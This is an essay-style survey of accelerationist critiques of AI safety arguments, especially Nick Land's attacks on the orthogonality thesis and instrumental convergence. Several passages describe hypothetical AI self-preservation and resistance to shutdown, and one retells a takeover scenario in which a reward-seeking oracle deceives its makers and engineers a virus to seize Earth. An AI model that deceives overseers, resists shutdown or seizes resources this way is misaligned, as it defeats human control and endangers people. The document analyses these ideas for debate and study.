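# Accelerationist and techno-optimist critiques of AI safety: the claim that its picture of intelligence is confused

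## The safety argument and the people who reject it

AI safety is research aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The fear among its researchers that such systems could kill everyone depends largely on the argument that intelligence is a skill, which can serve a pointless or terrible end as well as a good one. Since the early 2010s, some writers and technologists have replied that this picture of intelligence is confused. Some are accelerationists, who want technology and markets to move faster or think that nobody can hold them back. Some are neoreactionaries, members of an anti-democratic online movement. Others are techno-optimists, who see technological growth as the main source of human good.

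The critics disagree about where the confusion lies. The English philosopher Nick Land holds that intelligence generates its own purposes. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), thinks that it serves a physical tendency. The investor Marc Andreessen considers AI a tool that wants nothing, and the blogger Curtis Yarvin doubts that much greater intelligence would bring much more power. Some of these objections contradict each other. Land and Andreessen, for example, disagree about whether AI has purposes of its own, so at most one of them can be right about what the safety researchers got wrong.

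### The argument

In compressed form, the argument under attack runs:

1. Intelligence is skill at achieving goals.
2. That skill can serve almost any final goal, meaning anything that an agent pursues for its own sake.
3. Almost any final goal makes survival and resources useful.
4. So a very capable system with the wrong final goal would endanger people.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard academic form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately chose a narrower sense than most people have in mind when they praise someone's intelligence. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those on future Tuesdays. The man would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a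 twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a system might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that skill can serve almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and a possible artificial agent at nearly every point. He writes that nearly every degree of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very stupid system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

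Bostrom finds some support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, no amount of learning will by itself give a mind new final goals. But the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough standing desire might override whatever motivation beliefs supply, or a mind might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Engineers might even build a powerful optimiser with nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

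A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi doesn't value survival for its own sake, but it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it will calculate more decimals if it keeps running. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a version of itself with a different goal would calculate fewer decimals. It has reasons to think better, to improve its technology and to gather matter and energy for more computers. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share them. Even an agent with a modest final goal may keep gathering resources. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, if it had nothing else to do, keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it really has 32.

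Bostrom took the idea of convergent instrumental goals from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had described "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would show unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it. Land kept Omohundro's word, and much of his disagreement with Bostrom is about whether such goals remain means to other ends.

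Bostrom lists a fair number of exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. Intelligence uses resources, so an agent that can get by with less of it may prefer less. People sometimes change their final goals deliberately, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to value the child in a way they do not yet. The argument that an agent would keep acquiring resources without limit is clearest for a singleton, a single agent or order that controls the world without effective rivals. Bostrom concedes that strategic considerations among rivals of similar power complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands.

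The pi machine could be dangerous without malice, because human beings are made of matter it could use and they might interfere with it. It could cooperate with them for as long as that yielded more decimals, and turn on them as soon as it expected destroying them to yield more. Its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence that it would continue to behave well.

The conclusion makes two further assumptions, one in the word "wrong" and the other in the words "very capable". The first is that somebody might well build a system with the wrong goal. The orthogonality thesis does not establish this, since it concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds separately that a machine with a simple goal such as calculating pi is probably easier to build than one with humane values, and he notes that giving a superintelligence any chosen goal might be hard. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *a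 tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that arguments like Bostrom's show only that almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation is contradictory or physically impossible, a very weak result that leaves open how likely any pairing is. The second assumption is that a sufficiently intelligent system would have the power to act on its goal despite human resistance. Yarvin disputes this, and he could be right even if Bostrom is right about everything else.

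### Weak and strong orthogonality

The usual example of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who did the most to turn AI safety into a field, uses it to separate two claims that people often confuse.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens credibly offering a human a million dollars for every paperclip. The human would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. He would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plans would produce many, while still attending to needs such as eating. These are ordinary factual questions. The weak thesis is that, since they can be answered, at least one possible agent would answer them and act on the answers without payment, because it wants paperclips.

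The strong thesis is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. Any difficulty in building it comes from the problem of making paperclips, not from the oddness of the goal. Some goals are still hard for any agent. A person could not make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid, and an agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no better.

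Yudkowsky also states what would refute the strong form. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and this blind spot limited its intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would have no such blind spot and could outthink it. The strong thesis would then be false, because the odd goal itself would make the maximiser less intelligent. The weak thesis might still be true, because the handicapped maximiser would still exist. Most of the serious objections to orthogonality are attempts to show that some goals limit intelligence in this way.

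The arguments in favour vary in quality. One appeals to the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances of being true. Yudkowsky admits that this argument would work for any property. It also doesn't address which of those minds a real method of construction would reach. A better argument is that a paperclip maximiser need not love knowledge to keep up with minds that do. If physics is useful for making paperclips, a clever maximiser can see that as well as its critics can, and will study physics for that reason. There are also mathematical descriptions of agents with unlimited computing power that pursue any goal they are given. The simplest of these agents cannot modify themselves, and Yudkowsky accepts that they alone would leave open whether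 self-reflection forces a particular goal on a mind.

The thesis is a claim about what can exist, which makes it narrower than its reputation suggests. It does not imply that every design can take every goal, since some architectures can only care about their own sensory inputs or reward signals. It also does not imply that all moralities are equally good, or that anyone would want to build a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky defends it because two practical claims depend on it: people could build a benevolent AI, and if they tried and failed, the AI would not become benevolent on its own.

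Critics cannot refute the thesis just by defining intelligence so that only things with reasonable goals count as intelligent. The paperclip maximiser would no longer qualify, but a machine that can take apart planets for raw material is just as dangerous whatever we call it. A mistake in the safety researchers' picture of intelligence matters only if it makes a difference to what machines would do.

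### The critics

Land (born 1962) taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1994 he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," a line quoted in The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. In 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick, an experimental group that mixed continental philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and the occult. He left the university in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. In 2012 he published a long essay that, according to the magazine profile *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, gave neoreaction a philosophical grounding and its other name, the Dark Enlightenment.

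Neoreaction already existed by then. Yarvin (born 1973), a software developer, had started his blog *Unqualified Reservations* in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He argued that democracy had failed and that a state should have something like a chief executive with the powers of a monarch. The movement never had a single programme. Religious traditionalists and ethno-nationalists were uneasy allies of the techno-commercialists, who cared most about markets, technology and the freedom to leave one political order for another. Land was a techno-commercialist and had little patience with the other two groups.

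Effective accelerationism came a decade later and had different origins. Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 and co-founded it with another pseudonymous user, bayeslord. Verdon had worked on machine learning at a large technology company and left after three years, disgusted by what he saw as its preference for status-seekers over builders. *Forbes* published his real name against his will in December 2023. The movement's name is a dig at effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work, as Nadia Asparouhova explains in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024). Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped create one of the first popular web browsers, adopted the label and published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023.

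The people who reject the safety argument want different things, even though Andreessen names Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. "The techno-capital machine works for us," Andreessen writes in the manifesto. In *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê interprets Land's philosophy as an attack on that kind of confidence. On Lê's account, Land thinks that capitalism and AI are more likely to dispose of human beings than to serve them, and that human distress at the prospect is a kind of narcissism. The New World adds that Land would firmly deny being an optimist.

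Their politics differ as well. Land and Yarvin reject democracy outright, whereas e/acc began with no such commitment. A Twitter poll found its followers split roughly evenly between left and right, though the poll was informal and the movement was small. Verdon called the contest between left and right the previous culture war. By 2024 several of e/acc's best-known sympathisers had come out for Donald Trump, as *The no-human future* recounts, and Andreessen later played a senior part in his transition team. Their support for an elected president is still very different from advocating monarchy.

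Outside e/acc, many techno-optimists have no link to neoreaction. The New Atlantis describes several groups that grew out of the public backlash against technology companies in the 2010s, of which the readers of Land and Yarvin are only one. Another formed around the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who called in 2019 for a new science of progress. Others went into housing policy or San Francisco city politics. A person can want more nuclear power stations and faster drug approval without having a view on the final goals of a superintelligence.

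Security agencies also use the word "accelerationist" in an unrelated sense, for white supremacists who commit acts of terror in the hope of setting off a race war.

### Shared origins

The critics and the safety researchers came from much the same intellectual circles. From 1988 a group of libertarian transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, formed around a magazine named *Extropy* and later an email list. These Extropians believed in boundless expansion and in order that arises without a planner, ideas that would fit in an e/acc post. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote on the list. When Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, its purpose was in effect accelerationist, since it aimed to bring superintelligence about sooner. By 2005, according to The New Atlantis, the institute had turned to the risks. It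 later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the chief organisations of AI safety.

Yudkowsky and Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and the forum LessWrong split off from it in 2009. *Neoreactionary movement*, a RationalWiki entry, treats LessWrong as an early home of neoreactionary ideas and says that Yarvin often commented on *Overcoming Bias*. RationalWiki is satirical and hostile, so its account calls for some caution. Yarvin's comments suggest that he read the blog and wanted its audience, but they don't show how many other readers agreed with him.

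Michael Anissimov is a stronger link. World Transformed's biography of him credits him with helping to conceive the Singularity Summit, a conference on transhumanist technologies, in 2005, when he was 21. He became media director of the Singularity Institute and co-organised the summit from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity. He later became a prominent neoreactionary.

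Anissimov still held the orthogonality thesis after he changed his politics, and he defended it against Land, even though the two had similar views on democracy. They disagreed about economics along the same lines. Anissimov thought the economy should serve some purpose beyond itself, and Land replied that in the modern world tools tend to replace the purposes they were made for.

Land accepts a large piece of the safety argument. In a podcast interview that The New World quotes, he goes through Omohundro's drives with approval: self-preservation, resource acquisition and, the one that interests him most, the "maximisation of cognitive ability". Bostrom has nearly the same list. Land disputes the idea that a superintelligence would have some further, arbitrary goal for these drives to serve.

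### What would follow if the critics were right

Critics of AI safety tend to conflate three conclusions: that AI safety's picture of intelligence is false, that there is no danger, and that the danger is real but not a reason to stop developing AI. An argument for one often doesn't support the others.

Yudkowsky gives two examples of views that deny orthogonality. In the first, every AI ends up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its makers intended. In the second, an AI built to make paperclips reflects on its goal, finds it stupid and decides to value all sapient life. If either view were true, Bostrom would be wrong about intelligence. But if the first were true, people would be in at least as much trouble as before and could do less about it, since no choice of goal would help. Land's view is closer to the first. A critic who wants to reassure anyone therefore has to show that the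 goals of advanced machines are not arbitrary and also where those goals would lead.

Even if Bostrom's account of goals is correct, AI might not be dangerous. If great intelligence brings little extra power, as Yarvin argues, a paperclip maximiser could exist and be no more than a nuisance. If machines want nothing, that removes only some of the danger. A tool without desires will not turn on its owner, but the owner may want to do harm with it, and it may still carry out a badly worded instruction thoroughly.

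The third position, that the danger is real and nobody should stop, is closer to what the founders of e/acc say when they are being serious. Both have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. "We think reliability engineering is valuable work," bayeslord wrote, in a post that The New Atlantis quotes. They object to slowing AI development out of fear. Someone can also hold this position because they think delay would cause more deaths than it prevents, or that no government could enforce a halt. Land holds it because he does not count the end of humanity as a decisive objection. These are judgements about politics and about what matters, which a theory of intelligence may inform but cannot settle.

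In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A reader who accepted every premise in Bostrom's paper could still have declined to sign because they thought six months was too short to solve anything.

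## Nick Land's claim that intelligence has no purposes outside itself

Land accepts that a superintelligence would pursue the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, but denies that it would pursue them for the sake of paperclips, decimals of pi or anything else. He argued this in a series of posts on his blog, *Outside in*, most compactly in "Against Orthogonality" (2013).

He reasons the same way about economics. In "Monkey Business", also from 2013, he took up Anissimov's demand that the economy serve something beyond itself. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, explains the demand with the example of food, which is not an end in itself because people eat in order to live. Wealth is likewise supposed to relieve poverty and free people for other things. If accumulating it becomes the goal and everything else has to give way, the means has become the end. Anissimov wanted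 to resist this reversal, but Land thinks that modernity consists of it, and describes a "maximization of resources folding into itself, as a commanding telos" (*telos* is Greek for purpose). "Monkey business" is his name for the ordinary human concerns that Anissimov wanted to protect.

### The argument of "Against Orthogonality"

Land sums up his opponents' position as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. A satnav's destination is transcendent because the driver types it in and nothing about finding routes favours one town over another. An immanent value is one that a thing has just by being what it is. If finding routes well always required an accurate map, accuracy would be immanent to route-finding.

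Pollack reproduces the central passages of the post. In plain words, they run:

1. Safety researchers treat values as standing outside intelligence.
2. They nevertheless admit that the Omohundro drives, such as self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity, belong to any advanced intelligence.
3. Nature has only ever made a final value by exaggerating an instrumental one.
4. Nobody who takes science seriously can look for purposes outside nature.
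5. So the Omohundro drives are all the real purposes there are.

Land's argument depends mostly on his claim about nature: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is the overgrowth of an organ or tissue, as when a muscle thickens with exercise. On this view, whatever people seem to value for its own sake is a means that has grown too large.

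### Final values with useful origins

Sexual desire supports Land's claim. It helped our ancestors to have children, and people now want sex even when they take care not to conceive. Kindness to strangers may have a similar history. In small groups, most of the people one helped were relatives or could return the favour, and the same feelings now lead some people to give a kidney to someone they will never meet. Music is harder to fit to the claim, because biologists disagree about whether it helped people to court or to bond, or is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons, such as hearing and speech. If it is a by-product, at least one final value arose without the exaggeration of an instrumental one, and Land's "never" is too strong. Still, he may be right about most cases. Pollack, who dislikes his conclusion, grants that the claim about nature may be true.

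This helps Land's argument much less than he thinks, because "instrumental" has two meanings here. Something can be instrumental because it serves a function in evolution, or because an agent pursues it to get something else. A mother's love for her child is instrumental only in the first sense. It helps to spread her genes, but she does not love the child for that reason, and may never have heard of genes. The Omohundro drives are instrumental in the second sense, since they are goals an agent adopts by working out what it needs.

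Evolution favored leaving descendants, sometimes at the expense of survival. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and human parents sometimes die to save their children. Evolution favored the drives on Omohundro's list only when they helped organisms reproduce. So even if every human value began as something useful to genes, many are not exaggerated forms of self-preservation or of a desire for resources.

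Something valued as a means can also become an end. Suppose a boy learns the piano to please his parents, and forty years later, after both have died, he still plays every evening with nobody listening. One can usually tell a means from an end by removing what the activity was supposed to achieve and seeing whether the desire for it remains. A commuter who starts working from home stops driving to the office, but a couple who use contraception still want sex. Land concedes the point when he describes how nature *generated* final values. If it did generate them, they exist, and their origins cannot show that only the Omohundro drives are real. He would need a separate argument that a purpose is unreal if it grew out of something else.

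The history also leaves open which other final values are possible. It records what evolution did to animals, and engineers who give a machine a goal may not be bound by it. Even if training a machine does resemble evolution, and exaggerates whatever happened to be useful along the way, the results would depend on the details of the training. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom as saying that an intelligent social species might, like us, show loyalty to its group and resent free-riders, but that an artificial mind need not care about such things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree". Minds with different histories would then get different final values by the route Land describes, which is more or less what safety researchers fear.

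### What the orthogonality thesis already allows

The standard reply to Land is that safety researchers can accept the Omohundro drives without giving up the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom put that thesis and instrumental convergence in the same paper because they are compatible. The pi machine and the paperclip maximiser would both try to acquire computers, one to calculate pi and the other to make paperclips.

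Land seems to have thought that defenders of the orthogonality thesis had conceded exceptions to it. bbnotes' *Anthropol*, an unsigned summary of lectures he gave in 2015, presents the instrumental drives as Bostrom's caveats to the thesis. The drives are not caveats, because an agent can have these instrumental goals whatever its final goal is.

Omohundro's argument for the drives creates a further problem for Land. On his website Self-Aware Systems (2007), Omohundro reasons that an agent prefers whatever action does most for its goals. Improving itself makes it better at reaching those goals over its entire future, so any sufficiently advanced AI will want to improve itself. Without goals for the improvement to serve, this argument gives no reason to expect it. Land accepts Omohundro's conclusion but rejects the premise that supports it, so he needs a new argument.

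The drives also vary with the final goal. In an essay on AI and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that some agents have more to gain from power than others. An agent that gets less and less out of each additional resource has little reason to fight for all of them, and an agent whose goals end on a certain date has no use for power afterwards. Carlsmith takes the risk from power-seeking AI seriously, but he thinks one of the weaker parts of the case is the claim that nearly all agents converge on the dangerous kinds of power-seeking. This variation is easy to explain if the drives serve other goals. Land would have to explain why purposes that supposedly don't depend on any other goal vary so much with the agent's other goals.

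To answer the standard reply, Land has to show that something causes the means to replace the end. Perhaps a mind that thinks hard enough about an arbitrary goal gives it up, or minds with arbitrary goals lose to minds without them. Land argues for both elsewhere. Either would be an objection to Bostrom, but neither follows from the claim that human values have instrumental origins.

"More thought", another of the blog posts, contains a more positive argument. "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself," Land writes, and he appeals to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation. But his own Darwinism supplies a counterexample, since our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years without any of them having to value intelligence for its own sake. Natural selection favoured those who had more surviving children. Likewise, today's AI systems become more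 capable because companies want better products. Land's claim is more plausible for a machine that directs its own improvement, which would have to want to be more intelligent. But it could want intelligence only as a means to some other goal, and that wouldn't be enough to support his claim.

In the 2015 lectures, Land tried to close this gap. According to bbnotes, he argued that an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter, presupposes a machine whose most basic motive is to become smarter. He found the paperclip maximiser a peculiar example because making paperclips does nothing for the machine's intelligence. That is true, but a goal does not usually have to improve the means of reaching it. Many medical students spend years learning anatomy so that they can operate on patients, even though operating is not how they learn it.

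Land also argued in the lectures that evolution put animals under enormous pressure to use their intelligence for reproduction, which kept it from ever developing freely. Machines have no such constraint unless engineers build one in, and that may be harder than building the AI. Many safety researchers would agree that giving a machine a chosen goal is very hard. But a machine that lacks the goal its makers intended would not necessarily value thinking for its own sake. It might have some accidental goal left over from its training, or several that conflict.

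### Purposes outside nature

Pollack objects to a different step, Land's claim that searching for purposes outside nature has not "the slightest prospect of success". He calls this a statement of faith, which Land may believe and may even be right about, but cannot know to be true. He adds that whole civilisations have lived by the opposite view. The objection is fair, since Land asserts the point without arguing for it, but it will not trouble a reader who already thinks that nature is all there is.

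The rest of Pollack's objection should trouble that reader, because it grants for the sake of argument that there is no purpose above nature for anyone to serve. People are then free to choose their own goals. Pollack says that he might work for the health and harmony of human societies, try to master himself, or simply love his neighbour. Nothing in Land's naturalism forbids these goals or requires anyone to put intelligence first, because if no purpose has authority over us, the growth of intelligence doesn't either. Pollack concludes that he sides with humans whether or not Land is right.

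Pollack also thinks that Land forces his opponents either to put God at the top of their hierarchy of aims or to admit that the choice of aims is free. But orthogonality in Bostrom's sense does not require a hierarchy with anything special at the top. The confusion comes from the word "transcendent", which Land first uses for values outside *intelligence* and then treats as if it meant values outside *nature*. A paperclip maximiser's goal would be outside its intelligence, in the sense that its intelligence did not supply it, but the goal would still be a natural arrangement of matter in a computer, as the satnav's destination is. Ruling out supernatural purposes therefore does not rule out a paperclip maximiser.

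### "Hell-Baked" and the loyalty owed to selection

In "Hell-Baked", Land sets out the broader view behind these arguments. He accepts the label "Social Darwinist", by which he means that human beings are wholly inside the Darwinian process and cannot judge it from outside. Natural selection produced everything complex or well adapted in living things by killing off most variants, so Land concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He adds that whatever is spared from selection degenerates, and he applies this to societies and cultures as well as to genes. If he is right, a value that engineers build into a machine to protect it is unlikely to last, because values survive only by continuing to win out over others.

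As a history of life this is overstated, but recognisable. Land's claim that selection must continue for anything good to survive is more plausible for genes than for cultures. Harmful mutations do tend to build up over many generations when selection relaxes. But cultures can preserve good things in other ways, even if selection was needed to produce them. A monastery that copied a manuscript, for example, could correct the errors against an older copy, without monasteries with bad texts having to die out.

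Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Land in the long essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He accepts much of Land's description. He uses Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children, as a name for uncoordinated competition. Carlsmith quotes the essay at length and summarises its reasoning. Competition rewards power, and power is different from goodness, so whoever gives up something good for more power is more likely to win. Competition may have built human values, but it will also erode them wherever they are too great a competitive disadvantage.

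Alexander concludes that people should fight back. The forces that rule the universe, he writes, "call them what you want, Moloch, Gnon, whatever", want humanity dead, along with art, science, love and consciousness itself. Gnon is Land's name for nature, or nature's God. Alexander's remedy is "a Gardener over the entire universe", a singleton that would protect human values from competition, and he hopes that superintelligence will make one possible. His argument denies that people owe anything to the process that made them, without refuting Land's history of that process, just as someone who exists because her grandparents met in a bombed city can still oppose the next war.

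Alexander admits that his remedy is dangerous, because someone with the power to coordinate everything might turn out to be Stalin. Carlsmith thinks that Alexander accepts much of this risk. He also sees an uncomfortable likeness between an AI that wants to rule the universe and the people who fear it, since they would like the universe to be ruled by someone who shares their values. Carlsmith lists questions that Alexander's argument leaves open, including how badly goodness does in competition and how well minds cleverer than ours would coordinate. Alexander wavers on the first, saying that goodness is somehow "still here" and that its enemies meet with a surprising number of accidents. If honesty and kindness help groups to cooperate, and cooperation helps them to win, then Alexander's case for the Gardener weakens, and so does any suggestion that selection must favour the ruthless.

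Carlsmith's objection to Land is moral. He sums up the attitude he opposes as "might made it is, therefore it was ought", and asks whether anyone really means it. Someone loyal to strength wherever it leads would have to support prison camps if the people who ran them won, or a swarm of self-copying machines that ate people and built nothing of value. He thinks very few accelerationists apart from Land would go so far. He also remarks that physics will win in the end and needs no help from anybody. If Land replies that he is only describing what will happen, he gives nobody a reason to be on its side, and his contempt for monkey business is just his own preference.

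In Yudkowsky's picture, agents want power as a means, whereas the accelerationists who remind Carlsmith of Nietzsche seem to value it in itself. Carlsmith mentions the worry, which he connects with Alexander, that competition might eventually favour agents that want power for its own sake. If it did, instrumental goals really would turn into final ones. That would give Land the mechanism that "Against Orthogonality" lacks, but it would rest on a forecast about competition, not on the nature of intelligence.

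### Why Land does not count extinction as an objection

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence with only Omohundro drives would have no use for human beings and would probably destroy them. Land does not dispute this. According to *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he believes that digital superintelligence will kill everyone, and some of his followers in San Francisco ask whether they should help it arrive sooner.

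Land replies that the protest is no argument against his theory, and in one sense he is plainly right. Whether intelligence has purposes outside itself does not depend on how badly the answer turns out for us, just as an asteroid does not change course because its impact would be terrible. People who reject his account of minds because they dislike where it leads are making a mistake.

But even if the prospect of extinction doesn't count against a theory, it can still be a reason not to build something. Here Land relies on a value judgement that human survival is not the standard for judging the future. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* traces this view to his earlier career, when he loathed the language of human rights and human values and set out to debunk the idea of a common humanity on which it depends. In his later posts, he treats human values as something natural selection happened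 to produce in one species of ape, and he sees no reason why they should bind whatever comes next.

This applies equally to Land. His admiration for intelligence came out of the same evolutionary process as other people's love of their children. If nobody can condemn evolution from outside it, Land can't endorse it from outside either. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately impolite lecture against Land, the philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks positions that have been made immune to reasons. Land comes close to holding such a position when he treats objections as monkey business, because that would rule out any objection a human could make.

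Land therefore supports two of the three conclusions that critics of AI safety tend to conflate. He holds that the safety researchers' picture of intelligence is false, and that the danger is real but no reason to stop developing AI. Only the first claim depends on his theory of intelligence. Someone who accepted that theory and still wanted humanity to survive would have a stronger case for halting AI development than Bostrom does, because no choice of goals for the AI would help.

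## Whether a mind that thinks well must revise its goals

In "Stupid Monsters", Land argues against the paperclip maximiser more directly than he does in his account of where values come from. He thinks a machine clever enough to turn planets into paperclips would be too clever to keep wanting paperclips. The title sums up his complaint that the monster safety researchers imagine is brilliant about everything except its own purpose. If he is right, a mind would have a reason to drop an arbitrary goal, and his argument from the origin of values did not supply that reason.

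Land's argument starts from what a machine would have to do to become superintelligent. In *Book review* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who writes on LessWrong as jessicata, quotes his description of an advanced intelligence as something "whose cognitive performance is (irreducibly) an action upon itself". A chess program can keep improving at chess without ever examining itself, while a machine that redesigns itself has to inspect its own memory and methods. Land sees no reason why it wouldn't inspect its goals too.

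### Examining a goal and giving it up

This runs together three claims: that a superintelligence can examine its goals, that it will, and that it will then abandon them.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that an intelligent machine can examine its goals. Bostrom's pi machine keeps its goal because it has considered what would happen if it had a different one. A machine that rewrites itself will probably examine its goals too. To build a successor that makes paperclips, it must specify the goal precisely, and its existing goal may not settle whether a plastic clip counts, or a clip the size of a molecule, which could never hold paper. Settling such questions will make its goal more definite, and perhaps slightly different.

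According to Taylor, Land offers two precedents for a mind abandoning its goal. Evolution failed to make human beings devote themselves to spreading their genes, and Moses failed to keep his people faithful in the long run. Yudkowsky also cites evolution's failure, as a reason to expect that an AI will not have the goals its makers intended. But evolution gave human beings hunger, lust and love of their children, and most people still have all three. They did not start out wanting above all to spread their genes, so the example doesn't show a mind examining its goal and giving it up.

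Moses is a better example, because many people accepted his law, and when their descendants reflected on it, some rejected it and others kept it. The medieval philosopher Maimonides thought deeply about the law and spent years codifying it.

### What could make a goal look foolish

A mind that gives up a goal because it is foolish needs a standard for judging it foolish. Another of Land's posts, "Pythia Unbound", shows how hard it is to find one. Land names a superintelligence after Pythia, the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. The post responds to a scenario that worries safety researchers, in which engineers build a machine to answer questions and reward it by pressing a button. The machine acts to get as many presses as possible. It gives helpful answers until people trust it. Then, when someone asks it to cure a rare disease, it supplies the design for a virus that is really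 a tiny machine under its control. The virus converts the Earth into equipment that presses the button billions of times a second and protects it from every threat, including the eventual expansion of the Sun.

Land is delighted by the machine's escape, but he urges it to forget about the button and put everything into becoming more intelligent. Yet the machine in the story has already thought about the button extremely well, working out how to deceive its makers and outlast the solar system. It can judge Land's advice only by the number of button presses, and by that standard the advice is terrible.

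People sometimes find one of their goals foolish when they judge it by their other desires. A man who has spent ten years and most of his savings on a model railway may wonder why he did it, because he misses his children or wishes he had travelled. Such experiences make it seem natural that a mind that thinks well must revise its goals, but a machine with a single final goal has no other desires to judge that goal by. A machine with several goals could judge one by the others, and current training methods may well produce machines like that. Which goals it kept would then depend on which ones it had, and those need not include thinking.

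Some goals fail by a standard that any mind could apply. A woman who wants above all to please Zeus will have nothing left to do once she learns that he doesn't exist. Other goals contradict themselves. Wanting more paperclips has neither defect, since paperclips exist and there can always be more of them. A mind might also discover that its goal was morally wrong, if there are moral facts to discover. But as Bostrom points out, a mind might be very capable without being able to grasp such facts or be moved by them.

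Land suggests his own standard in "Intelligence and the Good", which is that more intelligence is better than less from the point of view of increasing intelligence. He says people who notice their own stupidity can learn to accept it or look for a way out, and he calls even the most confused struggle towards intelligence "immanently 'good'". He adds that if it were not good, we might as well all give up.

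Land's standard gives a paperclip maximiser a reason to change its goal only if the machine already accepts that standard. By that standard, the machine looks foolish because it uses matter for clips that it could have used for thinking. But if the aim is to make paperclips, any thinking that doesn't lead to more clips looks just as foolish. Land's remark about giving up doesn't help him either, because a person can want to be more intelligent for the sake of some other goal. A doctor who keeps misdiagnosing her patients, for example, has good reason to want to be cleverer so that she can help them.

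### Gandhi's two pills

Safety researchers use a thought experiment about Gandhi to explain why an intelligent agent would protect its goals. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them after taking it. The later Gandhi would be content with murder, but the present Gandhi makes the choice, and he judges the outcome by his current values. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it value poetry instead.

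In his post "Will-to-Think", which Taylor quotes, Land calls this example "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought". Gandhi knows exactly what the original pill will do to him, so he can evaluate the change without undergoing it. Land proposes a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also lead him to "revise his volitional orientation", perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot work out in advance what he would come to want, because only his more intelligent self could follow the reasoning. Wanting to take this pill is what Land calls the will to think, the desire to become more intelligent even if one's present values change as a result.

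Land's pill is closer to the real problem. An AI that makes itself much more intelligent cannot fully predict what it will conclude afterwards, just as a student starting a philosophy degree cannot. But Gandhi can still use his present values to decide whether to take the pill. Suppose he expects to prevent 100 killings as he is, 10,000 with a better mind and the same values, and none if his values change and he becomes indifferent to violence. He should then take the pill if he has more than a 1 in 100 chance of keeping his values. If the change would instead lead him to cause 10,000 killings, he needs a slightly better than even chance of keeping them.

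The numbers are invented, and Land could reply that Gandhi has no way to estimate such chances. That uncertainty makes the choice harder, but it isn't a reason to take the pill. If Gandhi takes it because he expects to save more lives, he still wants intelligence only as a means, as a paperclip maximiser would if it took the same gamble.

### Whether to trust anything above intelligence

Land thinks the choice about the pill depends on a yes-or-no question: "Is there anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing? He holds that any answer except no is "self-destructively contradictory". As best one can reconstruct it, the argument goes:

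1. Anyone who trusts something above intelligence either has reasons for doing so or has none.
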